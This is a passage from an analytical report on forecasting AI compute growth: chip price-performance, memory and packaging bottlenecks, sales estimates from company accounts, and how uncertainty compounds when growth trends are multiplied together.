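From 2023 to 2025, this average grew 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, but it grew very unevenly. The next table shows the average in selected quarters, calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each type of chip, on a scale where the H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

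| Quarter | Share of spending on H100 and H200 | Share on Blackwell | Average speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

Average price-performance grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, because buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and the similar H200, whose price barely changed. Sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, also kept the average down, because its price-performance was only about a third of the H100's. The average then doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, which has about twice the H100's price-performance. Most had switched by the end of 2025, and the average rose only about 2% in the last quarter.

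The long-run rate for Nvidia's best chips is similar. In constant dollars, the GB300, a late version of Blackwell, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, but Epoch AI rates it as roughly 200 times as powerful. Price-performance therefore rose 37-fold, or about 1.49x a year over nine years. This gain includes the one-time jump from matrix units, which the P100 lacked.

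Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so doubling the speed by halving the length of the numbers leaves the result unchanged. The result rises if the speed more than doubles. This probably explains why the GB300 gives about a third more speed per dollar than the earlier GB200 on this measure. Nvidia raised the 4-bit speed by half and left the 8-bit speed unchanged, so a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers would get none of that gain.

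### Prices and profit margins

A chip's price also includes its supplier's profit, which can change when the technology doesn't. If the gross margin is the part of the price left after production costs, then

price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

The B200, a Blackwell chip, has a margin of around 80%, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Dividing the production cost by one minus the margin gives a price of about $32,000. If competition pushed the margin down to 60%, the same chip would sell for about $16,000, and its price-performance would double.

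Some of Blackwell's advantage over the H100 may come from a lower margin. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* put the H100's margin above 85%. For a given production cost, cutting the margin from 85% to 80% lowers the price by a quarter and raises price-performance by a third. But the two margins come from different analysts, and a small error in either would change the result considerably.

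Production costs also reflect more than technical progress, because they depend on the price of memory. Memory accounts for nearly half of the B200's cost, while the silicon that does its calculations accounts for less than 15%. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending across the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. If memory becomes more expensive, price-performance falls even if the chips are just as fast.

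Epoch AI also values chips differently depending on who designs them. For Nvidia's chips, it uses the price customers pay. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so for these it uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much speed per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but part of the difference arises because the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. If TPUs take a larger share of spending, average price-performance will rise even if no chip improves.

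Discounts cause similar problems in comparisons of single systems. Colossus, the fastest system in March 2025, was 57 times as fast as Summit, the leader in 2019, and its hardware cost about 35 times as much. This implies that price-performance grew only about 1.08x a year, far below the fitted 1.36x. One reason is that Summit's owner, the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reportedly paid little more than half price for its AI chips.

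### Training costs

Growth in training compute also roughly matches growth in spending multiplied by growth in price-performance. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5x a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49x annual growth in price-performance gives 5.2x, close to the 5x annual growth in training compute.

The match is less exact than it looks, because the rates cover different periods. The training compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023, while Epoch AI's dashboard gives no period for the cost trend. Using the supercomputer study's price-performance growth of 1.36x instead gives 4.8x growth in training compute, which matches just as well. An average can also hide large differences between years. To raise training compute 5x, a developer has to spend 4.7 times as much if price-performance grows 6%, but only 2.5 times as much if it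 doubles.

The cost of training a model also differs from the cost of the cluster. Analysts usually spread the price of the hardware over its useful life and charge each run for the time it takes. If a cluster costs $4 billion and lasts four years, a three-month run costs $250 million in hardware, and a six-month run on the same cluster costs twice as much. The amount of computation per dollar is therefore

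price-performance × utilisation × useful life of the hardware

so the simple product of 3.5x and 1.49x is right only if utilisation and useful life stay the same.

The cost of training runs has grown faster than the cost of clusters, as expected when runs get longer. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. The hardware cost of leading supercomputers grew 1.92x a year. Multiplying this by 1.4x for longer runs gives 2.7x, within the interval. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also attributes part of the difference to growing staff costs, but the 2.4x rate doesn't include staff.

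### OpenAI's power and computing capacity

OpenAI is the best recent case for the power split. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives the company's capacity in gigawatts for three years. Epoch AI converted these figures into H100-equivalents using Nvidia's chip specifications and assumptions about which chips OpenAI used.

| End of year | Power, gigawatts | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
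|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | about 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | about 400,000 | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | about 1.7 million | 1,100 |

In 2025, power grew about 3.2x and computing capacity about 4.2x, so energy efficiency improved about 1.34x. The supercomputer study found the same rate for 16-bit speed but only 1.26x for 8-bit speed, which is what H100-equivalents measure. That study ended before Blackwell chips had reached many clusters.

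Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, calls the gigawatt figures "compute" and says compute tripled each year. A forecaster who took this literally would leave out the gain in efficiency and put two-year growth at 9.5x instead of about 17x. Rounding also makes the growth estimate uncertain, since 0.2 gigawatts could stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25.

Epoch AI's conversion starts from the power figures, so it cannot confirm them. Spending gives a more independent check. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025. If OpenAI's capacity grew at a steady rate during the year, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, and the company paid about $2 an hour for each. Epoch AI made a similar comparison using plausible rental prices and reached broadly the same capacity.

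Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster, at 4x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Forecasters have to account for rental prices when they convert these sums into computing power, because both companies rent most of theirs and prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. If OpenAI paid the higher price for everything it rents, three times the money would buy only 2.3 times as many hours on the same chips. Long contracts at older prices would reduce this effect, and newer chips would do more work in each hour.

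### Choosing a split

The dollar split is best for questions about budgets. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), for example, examines whether Anthropic's planned data centres cost more than it can raise. The forecaster should use the price that the buyer in question will pay, because a developer who rents Nvidia chips gets less compute per dollar than Google gets from its own TPUs.

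Watts are the natural starting point for planning power supplies. If total speed grows 2.54x a year and efficiency 1.34x, a utility has to supply about 1.9 times as much power each year. Companies also announce many of their plans in gigawatts. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's commitment to secure 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. At OpenAI's average efficiency at the end of 2025, 10 gigawatts would run about 9 million H100-equivalents. If efficiency improved 1.34x a year for four more years, the same power would run about 29 million.

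Spending on electricity understates the importance of power. Energy makes up only 2% to 6% of the cost of developing a frontier model, so a developer could afford much higher electricity prices but would still need a site with enough power.

Counting chips works best for estimating factory output, because wafer and packaging capacity limits how many chips factories can make, whatever the chips sell for. The forecaster has to keep the unit constant, since one Blackwell package uses as much silicon as two H100s.

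A developer needs chips, money and power, so a forecaster with separate projections for each should multiply each projection by the matching rate of hardware improvement and use the lowest result. Suppose a developer can order 1.8 times as many chips, spend 2 times as much and get 1.5 times as much power. At the supercomputer study's rates of improvement, the chips would allow 2.9x growth and the money 2.7x, but the power would allow only 2.0x. The developer could use some of the spare money to buy more energy-efficient chips, which would raise growth above 2.0x but lower the speed it gets for each dollar.

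## How do forecasters project the world's total AI computing capacity?

Forecasters can start by estimating how many chips factories are able to make each year, since this limits how much computing capacity the world can add. They convert the chips into H100-equivalents, add them to the existing stock and subtract those that owners retire. They can make a second estimate from the industry's sales, using chipmakers' accounts.

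### From wafers to chips

An AI chip needs processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. Manufacturers cut the dies from logic wafers. HBM is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data fast enough for AI work. Advanced packaging joins several dies and memory into one working chip. TSMC makes most of the dies and does most of the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

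Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its dataset on chip components calculates how much of each input a given number of chips uses up. Rearranging its formulas gives the number of chips that each input allows:

chips from logic wafers = wafers × dies per wafer × share of dies that work / dies per chip

chips from packaging = packaging wafers × packages per wafer

chips from memory = gigabytes of HBM / gigabytes per chip

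Some packages fail, which wastes the dies and memory inside them. Output is therefore the smallest of the three numbers, multiplied by the share of packages that work.

Suppose that in one quarter suppliers can provide 100,000 logic wafers, 60,000 packaging wafers and 250 million gigabytes of HBM. A logic wafer holds 60 dies, of which 70% work, and each chip uses two, so there are enough dies for 2.1 million chips. Each packaging wafer holds 16 packages, which is enough for 960,000 chips. If each chip has 192 gigabytes of HBM, as Nvidia's B200 does, there is enough memory for 1.3 million chips. Packaging therefore limits production, and if 95% of packages work, the factories produce 912,000 chips. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, the quarter's output is equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s.

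Doubling the supply of logic wafers would add nothing to this output. Doubling the packaging would add only 36%, because memory would then run out. So if each of the three inputs grows 1.65x a year, the number of chips also grows 1.65x, rather than by the product of the three rates. A forecaster then multiplies that 1.65x by the growth in speed per chip.

A new chip design can also change which input limits production. Each of the later B300 chips has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so the HBM in the example would be enough for only 868,000 of them. Memory would then replace packaging as the limit.

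Suppliers publish few of these quantities. To estimate the number of logic wafers, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each manufacturing process by the price of a wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometre process, which at $20,000 a wafer means about 400,000 wafers. For packaging, Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates of capacity. For memory, it divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share. It assumes that packaging and memory go into chips about eight weeks before the chips are sold, so supply in one quarter mostly affects sales in the next.

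### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, applied the supply-side method for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. The forecast multiplies annual growth of 1.35x in chip efficiency (speed per unit of silicon area) by 1.65x in the area of silicon produced, which gives 2.23x. Dean rounds this to 2.25x.

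| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon produced, in H100-sized chips | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Speed per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Production, in H100-equivalents | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Stock at end of year, in H100-equivalents | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Spending on AI data centres | $110bn | $270bn | $400bn | $600bn | $1,000bn |
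| Power for AI data centres, gigawatts | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

The third row is the product of the first two, apart from rounding. The 2.25x figure is the growth rate of yearly production, but Dean can also use it for the stock because the two grow at the same rate when production growth is steady. In the table, production grows 12x from 2024 to 2027, and the stock grows just under 12x.

Measuring production by area avoids double-counting the silicon in two-die packages. The 1.35x yearly gain in speed per unit of area comes from Epoch AI's historical trend, which Dean checked against Nvidia's plans. He expected Rubin to have six times the H100's 16-bit speed and 2.4 times its area, a gain per unit of area of 2.5x in three years, or about 1.35x a year. The Rubin that Nvidia now makes has about twice the H100's 16-bit speed per unit of area. Dean assumed that the average chip would improve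 as fast as Nvidia's best chips, since Nvidia sells most of the chips and its competitors also depend on TSMC's processes.

For 2027, Dean raised the efficiency figure from the trend value of 2.2 to 2.4, because in the scenario AI companies have automated part of chip design by then and produce many chips specialised for running models. The higher figure adds about 5 million H100-equivalents to that year's production, too few to change the result much.

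Dean's estimate that silicon production will grow 1.65x a year relies more on judgement. TSMC had reportedly expanded its packaging capacity 2.5x between 2023 and 2024, but planned growth of only 1.6x a year through 2026. HBM production had also grown 2.5x, and SK Hynix expected demand to grow 1.6x. Dean thought both industries would exceed their plans and double capacity each year. Dean then divided by 1.2 because new packaging processes would lower yields and memory suppliers were moving from 8-layer stacks to 12 and 16 layers, which are harder to make. The result is 1.67, or roughly 1.65.

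Logic wafers did not limit the forecast before 2028. AI chips used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two most advanced processes in 2023. Dean calculated that even if their use doubled every year, they would need no more than about 40% of capacity by 2027. Four doublings of 3% make 48%, but Dean also expected TSMC to expand capacity by about 15% a year, which would reduce the share to 27%.

The starting stock is uncertain but has little effect on the forecast. Dean estimated that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100-equivalents in 2023 and had 60% of the market, for a total of 2 million. Epoch AI's later estimates for individual chips add up to 1.1 million for Nvidia but only 0.2 million for Google, the other large supplier. For 2024, both sources give a total of about 5 million. Setting Dean's stock at the end of 2023 to zero would lower the forecast for 2027 by only 4%.

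### Retirements

Dean's stock figures for 2024 through 2026 are slightly lower than the previous year's stock plus the year's production. The gap is 0.5 million in 2024, 1.5 million in 2025 and 3 million in 2026, which would mean owners retire 6% to 8% of their capacity each year, though rounding may explain part of it. There is no gap in 2027, and subtracting 7% that year as well would leave 93 million instead of 100 million.

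Actual retirements seem to have been smaller. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2024, the computing power in use from Nvidia's V100 and its relatives had fallen about a quarter below its peak, and that from the A100's generation about 8%. Together, these losses came to roughly 2.5% of all Nvidia computing power in use. Discarding old chips has little effect on the total because each generation typically falls below half of the stock about four years after its introduction.

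Other chips enter the stock late or never. According to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites, Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. These chips had already used wafers, packaging and memory, so a supply-side forecast would count them, while a count of sales would not. They equal about 3.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by then.

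### What limited output in 2025

In 2025, packaging and memory limited AI chip production, as Dean had expected. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity and 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory that year. They used only 10% of the most advanced logic wafers. Apple alone probably bought more 3-nanometre-class wafers than all four companies needed for their AI chips.

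The main bottleneck shifted from packaging to HBM during 2025. The four companies used 98% of packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and the four companies' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, when SK Hynix and Micron had sold out. The figures near 100% depend heavily on when Epoch AI assumes that chips used the inputs, so they are better evidence of which input was scarce than of how much was left.

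Memory became scarce partly because Nvidia's new chips used much more of it. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 in an H100, and about twice the silicon area, so memory per unit of area rose about 1.8x. Dean's 1.2x adjustment accounts for the difficulty of making taller stacks, but not for this increase. If every buyer had switched from the H100 to the B300 within a year, doubling the memory supply would have supported only about 11% more silicon area.

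Chip designers got more memory mainly because the world HBM market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion (1.9x) and the four companies' share of it rose from 66% to 90% (1.4x). Together, these increased the value of the memory they used by a factor of about 2.6. But their share can't rise much further, since going from 90% to 100% would multiply that value by only 1.1.

### Estimating sales from company accounts

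Chipmakers report revenue but seldom say how many chips of each type they sold. Epoch AI estimates these numbers from earnings reports, other company disclosures, analysts' research and media reports, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. For Nvidia, it starts with revenue from computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. As its *Methodology* for chip sales describes, Epoch AI divides this revenue among chip types using what Nvidia's managers say when they present the results, then divides each type's revenue by its price. For the last quarter of 2023, for example, about $10.6 billion in revenue from the H100 and H200, at $25,000 per chip, gives an estimate of 422,000 chips, with a 90% range from 356,000 to 501,000.

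Epoch AI estimates sales of Google's TPUs from Broadcom's revenue. Early in 2026, Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of AI revenue for one quarter. Epoch AI subtracted 40% for networking equipment and assumed that Google accounted for 85% of the rest, which left about $5.5 billion. From this it estimated sales of 441,000 TPUs in the first quarter of 2026. Each step adds uncertainty, so the 90% interval is wide, from 261,000 to 628,000.

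Revisions have sometimes been large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026 the organization cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after using Amazon's own disclosures. In January it had raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36% but its count of TPUs by only 5%, because it now assumed that Google had moved to newer models sooner. A forecaster can therefore have a fairly accurate chip count and still be far off on total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents.

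### Why 3.3x and 2.5x are both right

Epoch AI has estimated that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. In October 2026, it reported that the capacity chipmakers sell each quarter had grown 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI also calculated the first figure by fitting a trend to quarterly sales, so the two differ mainly in the period they cover, even though the first appears to describe installed capacity.

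Sales grew roughly 6x in 2023, when developers rushed to buy the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One year at 6x followed by two at 2.5x averages about 3.3x a year. A forecaster who extends the 3.3x trend is assuming that surges like the one in 2023 will happen again. Over three years, 3.3x a year compounds to 36x, compared with 16x at 2.5x a year.

The longer trend also has a gap in its data, because Epoch AI's figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024. Epoch AI expects this to make little difference because, it says, these companies made less than 10% of chips at the time. But in its table they account for about a quarter of the H100-equivalents sold in the first quarter of 2024, so part of the apparent growth that quarter came from adding them to the data. The trend since 2024 doesn't have this problem.

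Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. While most buyers are choosing the same generation, sales of computing power can grow only about as fast as the number of chips sold. Speed per chip jumps when a new generation arrives, and Nvidia had not recorded any revenue from its new generation, Rubin, by the end of its quarter in July 2026. A Rubin chip counts as almost nine H100s and a Blackwell chip as 2.5, so if Nvidia shipped the same number of chips but a quarter of them switched from Blackwell to Rubin, its sales of computing power would rise 1.6x.

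The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026 because the company shipped both more chips and faster ones. According to Epoch AI, it shipped roughly 800,000 chips totaling 2 million H100-equivalents, an average of 2.5 per chip, up from about 2.1 in the previous quarter. A TPUv7 counts as only 2.3, so some of the chips were probably a newer model. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of Google's TPU 8i during its fiscal third quarter. However, Epoch AI's figures are rounded, and a small error in either could bring the average below 2.3.

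### How well do H100-equivalents measure capacity?

All of these totals use a unit that measures only calculating speed. An H200 therefore counts as exactly one H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and a B300 counts the same as a B200, although it has 50% more memory. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where speed usually matters more than memory.

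The difference matters for inference, which means running a finished model. To write each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and the stored record of the conversation from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Each user supplies 8,000 tokens of text and receives 1,000 in reply. If chips can calculate and move data at the same time, a batch of requests takes as long as the slower of the two. Before allowing for inefficiencies, the times for B users are

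calculation: 1.5 × B milliseconds

moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

With 400 users, calculation takes 600 milliseconds and moving data takes 1,069. Doubling the chips' calculating speed would not shorten the batch, but doubling their memory bandwidth would cut it to 600 milliseconds. Above about 870 users, calculation takes longer than moving data, and H100-equivalents become a better guide.

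Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's total calculating speed was growing 3.4x a year and its total memory bandwidth 4.1x. It concluded that inference capacity would grow about 3.4x a year for both short and long inputs, which suggested that calculating speed was a good enough measure of growth.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6x in a year by this measure, while computing capacity grew only 2.6x. In agentic inference, a model works through a long task in many steps and repeatedly refers back to its earlier work. The average H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier (4.6 ÷ 2.6). On a logarithmic scale, 63% of the growth came from more computing capacity and 37% from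 hardware better suited to the task.

The two results are hard to reconcile, but communication between chips may explain much of the difference. SemiAnalysis points out that long conversations strain HBM capacity, and that agents reuse so much stored text that systems have to move it efficiently between machines. Epoch AI's May model included these transfers in a single efficiency factor for memory bandwidth, so it could have missed an improvement in the links between chips.

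Forecasters can keep using H100-equivalents for training, but they need another measure to estimate how many AI agents the world's chips could run. Dean had already switched to memory bandwidth for that part of the AI 2027 forecast. If both rates from November continued for two years, computing capacity would grow 6.8x and agentic capacity 21x, although one year of data is weak evidence for either trend.

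## How uncertain is a forecast made by multiplying trends?

Every growth rate in a decomposition is an estimate, and multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give the example of two factors that are each 20% too high. Their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, whereas their sum would be only 20% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplied forecasts are especially sensitive to errors in the same direction. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the uncertainty of a product depends on both the size of the errors and how they are related.

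### How errors combine

Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so the errors in the logarithms add up. Call these errors a and b for two factors. The error in the logarithm of the product is a + b, and its square is

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

If neither estimate is systematically too high or too low, the average value of a² is the variance of the first logarithm and the average of b² is the variance of the second. The average of ab is their covariance. It is positive if the two errors tend to have the same sign, negative if they tend to have opposite signs, and zero if they are independent. Each extra factor adds its own variance and a covariance with every other factor, so in general

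variance of log(product) = sum of the log variances + 2 × sum of the covariances

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two factors is their correlation, which lies between −1 and 1, times the product of their standard deviations.

Covariance in this sense depends on whether one factor tends to beat its forecast when the other does. Two factors can therefore both grow quickly for years without having any covariance.

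### Epoch AI's intervals

Epoch AI gives the 10th and 90th percentiles for each factor in its split of the largest training runs. On a log scale, each median lies close to the middle of its range, so it is reasonable to assume that the growth factors are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. In a bell curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart. Using natural logarithms,

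standard deviation = log(90th percentile / 10th percentile) / 2.56

For the number of chips, this is log(1.91/1.50)/2.56, or 0.094.

| Factor | 10th to 90th percentile, per year | Standard deviation of the log | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.36x to 1.48x | 0.033 | 6% |
| Number of chips | 1.50x to 1.91x | 0.094 | 51% |
| Training time | 1.37x to 1.71x | 0.087 | 43% |
| Product, if errors are independent | 3.1x to 4.3x | 0.132 | 100% |

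The 0.132 result is close to the 0.125 implied by Epoch AI's interval for the product, 3.58x to 4.93x. Epoch AI calculated that interval from models for which it had all three numbers, so it already includes any covariance. The match suggests that the errors in the three fitted trends are roughly independent, but this is weak evidence because each trend comes from a somewhat different group of models.

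A perfect estimate of speed per chip would reduce the product's standard deviation by only 3%, while halving the error in the number of chips would reduce it by 21%.

Multiplying the three low figures together, and then the three high ones, gives a range of 2.8x to 4.8x. That range covers about 80% of outcomes if the three errors always move together. If they are independent, it covers about 96%, which is too wide for an 80% range.

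An error in a yearly growth rate repeats every year, so over five years the standard deviation grows to 5 × 0.132, or 0.66. The three medians compound to growth of about 650x in five years, and the 80% range is a factor of about 2.3 either way, or from 280x to 1,500x. If the errors were perfectly correlated, their standard deviations would add up to 0.214 a year, and the five-year range would be a factor of 3.9 either way, or from about 165x to 2,600x.

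These ranges cover only the error in the fitted slopes. They assume that the trends continue and that Epoch AI picked the right models and starting year. Starting in 2017 instead puts the growth in speed per chip well above its range, and including the two versions of AlphaGo puts the growth in training compute below its range.

### Why the median is safer than the mean

A range that extends by the same factor in both directions is lopsided when measured in ordinary units. Suppose compute is equally likely to be half or double a central forecast of 100. The average of 50 and 200 is 125, because the doubling adds more than the halving takes away. For a log-normal quantity,

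mean = median × e^(variance of the log / 2)

The median of the five-year forecast is 650x whether the errors are independent or move together, but the mean depends on their correlation, which nobody has measured well. The mean is about 800x (24% above the median) if the errors are independent and about 1,150x (77% above) if they move together. Growth would fall short of the mean in 63% of cases with independent errors and 70% with errors that move together.

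Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecast median costs for much the same reason. They point out that the median doesn't require an estimate of the variance. The mean forecast also eventually starts to rise without limit, even for a technology that gets cheaper every year, because the variance from an uncertain slope grows with the square of the horizon while the trend grows only in proportion to it.

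### When factors move together

Demand is probably the main reason factors beat their forecasts together. When AI services sell well, developers can afford to buy more chips and to replace old chips with faster ones sooner. If investors lose confidence, developers cut back on both. A forecaster who misjudges demand will therefore be wrong about several factors in the same direction.

A fixed supply has the opposite effect. A site with 100 megawatts for its chips can run 100,000 chips that use one kilowatt each or 50,000 that use two. When new chips turn out bigger than the forecaster expected, speed per chip is higher than forecast and the number of chips is lower. A fixed budget also forces a choice between a few expensive chips and many cheap ones. Developers can also use more chips to shorten a run.

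The number of chips and training time have the largest errors in Epoch AI's split, so the correlation between them matters most. The table shows its effect on the five-year forecast.

| Assumption | Standard deviation per year | 80% range after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time have a correlation of −0.5 | 0.096 | 350x to 1,200x |
| All errors independent | 0.132 | 280x to 1,500x |
| Number and time have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.160 | 230x to 1,800x |
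| All three errors move together perfectly | 0.214 | 165x to 2,600x |

Past data may be a poor guide to these correlations. While money and electricity are plentiful, strong demand can raise every factor at once. When either runs short, more of one factor means less of another, and the correlation turns negative. Supercomputer builders faced a similar change after 2008, when they could no longer afford to keep adding processors at the old rate.

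### Double counting and missing factors

Random errors partly cancel when a forecaster multiplies several factors, but a mistake in the list of factors doesn't. If two factors include the same improvement, the forecast is too high by that improvement's growth factor, compounded each year. For example, if a trend for chip speed already includes the move to shorter number formats, and the forecaster multiplies by another 1.15x a year for formats, the forecast will be about twice as high as it should be after five years.

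Checking units catches some mistakes, such as multiplying dollars by FLOP/s per chip, which does not give a speed. But it would not catch the extra 1.15x for number formats, because that factor has no unit.

Leaving out a factor causes an error in the growth rate only if that factor changes. Utilisation, which Epoch AI left out of the split, may have grown about 1.1x a year. If that trend is real and continues, the five-year forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6. Epoch AI's 90% interval for utilisation growth, 1.0x to 1.2x, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.055. Including utilisation as a fourth independent factor would also widen the five-year range from a factor of 2.3 to a factor of 2.5.

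Forecasters can check for both kinds of mistake by multiplying the factors' past growth and comparing the product with the measured growth of the total. This works only if they measured every factor separately. If they calculated one factor as the remainder, like Moore's "cleverness", the product will always match the total, because the remainder includes the effect of anything they missed or counted twice.

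### How errors grow with the horizon

Even a perfectly measured trend would give imperfect forecasts, because each year brings surprises. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend. It changes by the same average amount each year, plus a random shock that permanently shifts the level from which the next year starts. If the shocks have a standard deviation of K and the forecaster estimates the trend from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error after h years is

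K² × (h + h²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks, whose variances add up year by year. The second comes from the estimated slope. Averaging m changes leaves a variance of K²/m, and since the same slope error repeats for h years, that variance is multiplied by h². (When m is small, uncertainty about K itself makes the errors somewhat larger.)

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with falling costs, including chemicals, solar panels and computer hardware. They made 6,391 forecasts of costs up to 20 years ahead, each starting from a past date and using only the previous six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. A year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another, so the shocks cancelled less than if each year were independent. The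 forecasts showed no significant bias at horizons of up to 11 years. At longer horizons, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast.

Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. The standard deviation of the yearly shocks was 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM (a computer's main memory), compared with about 0.1 or less for most chemicals. Farmer and Lafond do not know why, but suggest that investors may accept more risk in return for faster progress, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. Solar panel prices had fallen about 10% a year for decades, but with a standard deviation of 0.15, there was still a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

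A range based only on slope error leaves out the variance from shocks. By the formula, slope error accounts for half of the total variance when the horizon is as long as the record. Epoch AI's split covers about six years, so for a five-year forecast the shocks contribute 5 to the variance and slope error contributes 25/6, or about 4.2, which is less than half of the total.

A rough calculation can add the missing yearly shocks. If the 0.132 in Epoch AI's split came from averaging six yearly changes, the shocks would have a standard deviation of 0.132 × √6, or 0.32, the same as for hard disks. Adding them to the slope error would widen the five-year range from a factor of 2.3 to about 3.5 either way. This is only an illustration, because Epoch AI fitted straight lines through individual models instead of averaging yearly changes. It also leaves out the tendency of good years to follow good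 years, which would widen the range further.

Farmer and Lafond tested their method on costs, so it is most relevant to price-performance. In exploratory work, they found that production seemed more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend. The number of chips in a training run depends on production and on developers' decisions, so its trend may be less reliable than the trend in price-performance, even if both have been equally steady so far.

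### When splitting helps

Psychologists and forecasting researchers have tested whether people estimate a quantity more accurately when they split it into factors. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked people to estimate figures such as the number of packs of Polaroid film used in the United States in 1970. They concluded that splitting usually improves accuracy and rarely reduces it.

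MacGregor and Armstrong later found that this advice was too general. They put ten questions to 280 people, some of whom estimated each answer directly while others estimated factors that were then multiplied. Splitting the question into factors improved estimates for five of the six questions with very large answers. For the number of car accidents per year, it cut the typical error from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. But splitting made estimates worse for three of the four questions with answers below about 4,000. For the number of Argentine immigrants to the United States each year, the typical error rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. People were just as unsure of the factors as of the answer, and their errors did not cancel.

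Splitting an estimate into factors did little to make people realistic about their accuracy. Those who used factors expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 9% were. Those who answered directly expected 39%, but only 11% were.

These results support splitting a total into factors when a forecaster knows little directly about the total but something about the factors. A secret training run is a good example, because few outsiders have any sense of what 10^26 FLOP means but some can estimate how many chips a data centre holds. The experiments are less relevant to forecasts of training compute in general, because forecasters already have years of measured totals.

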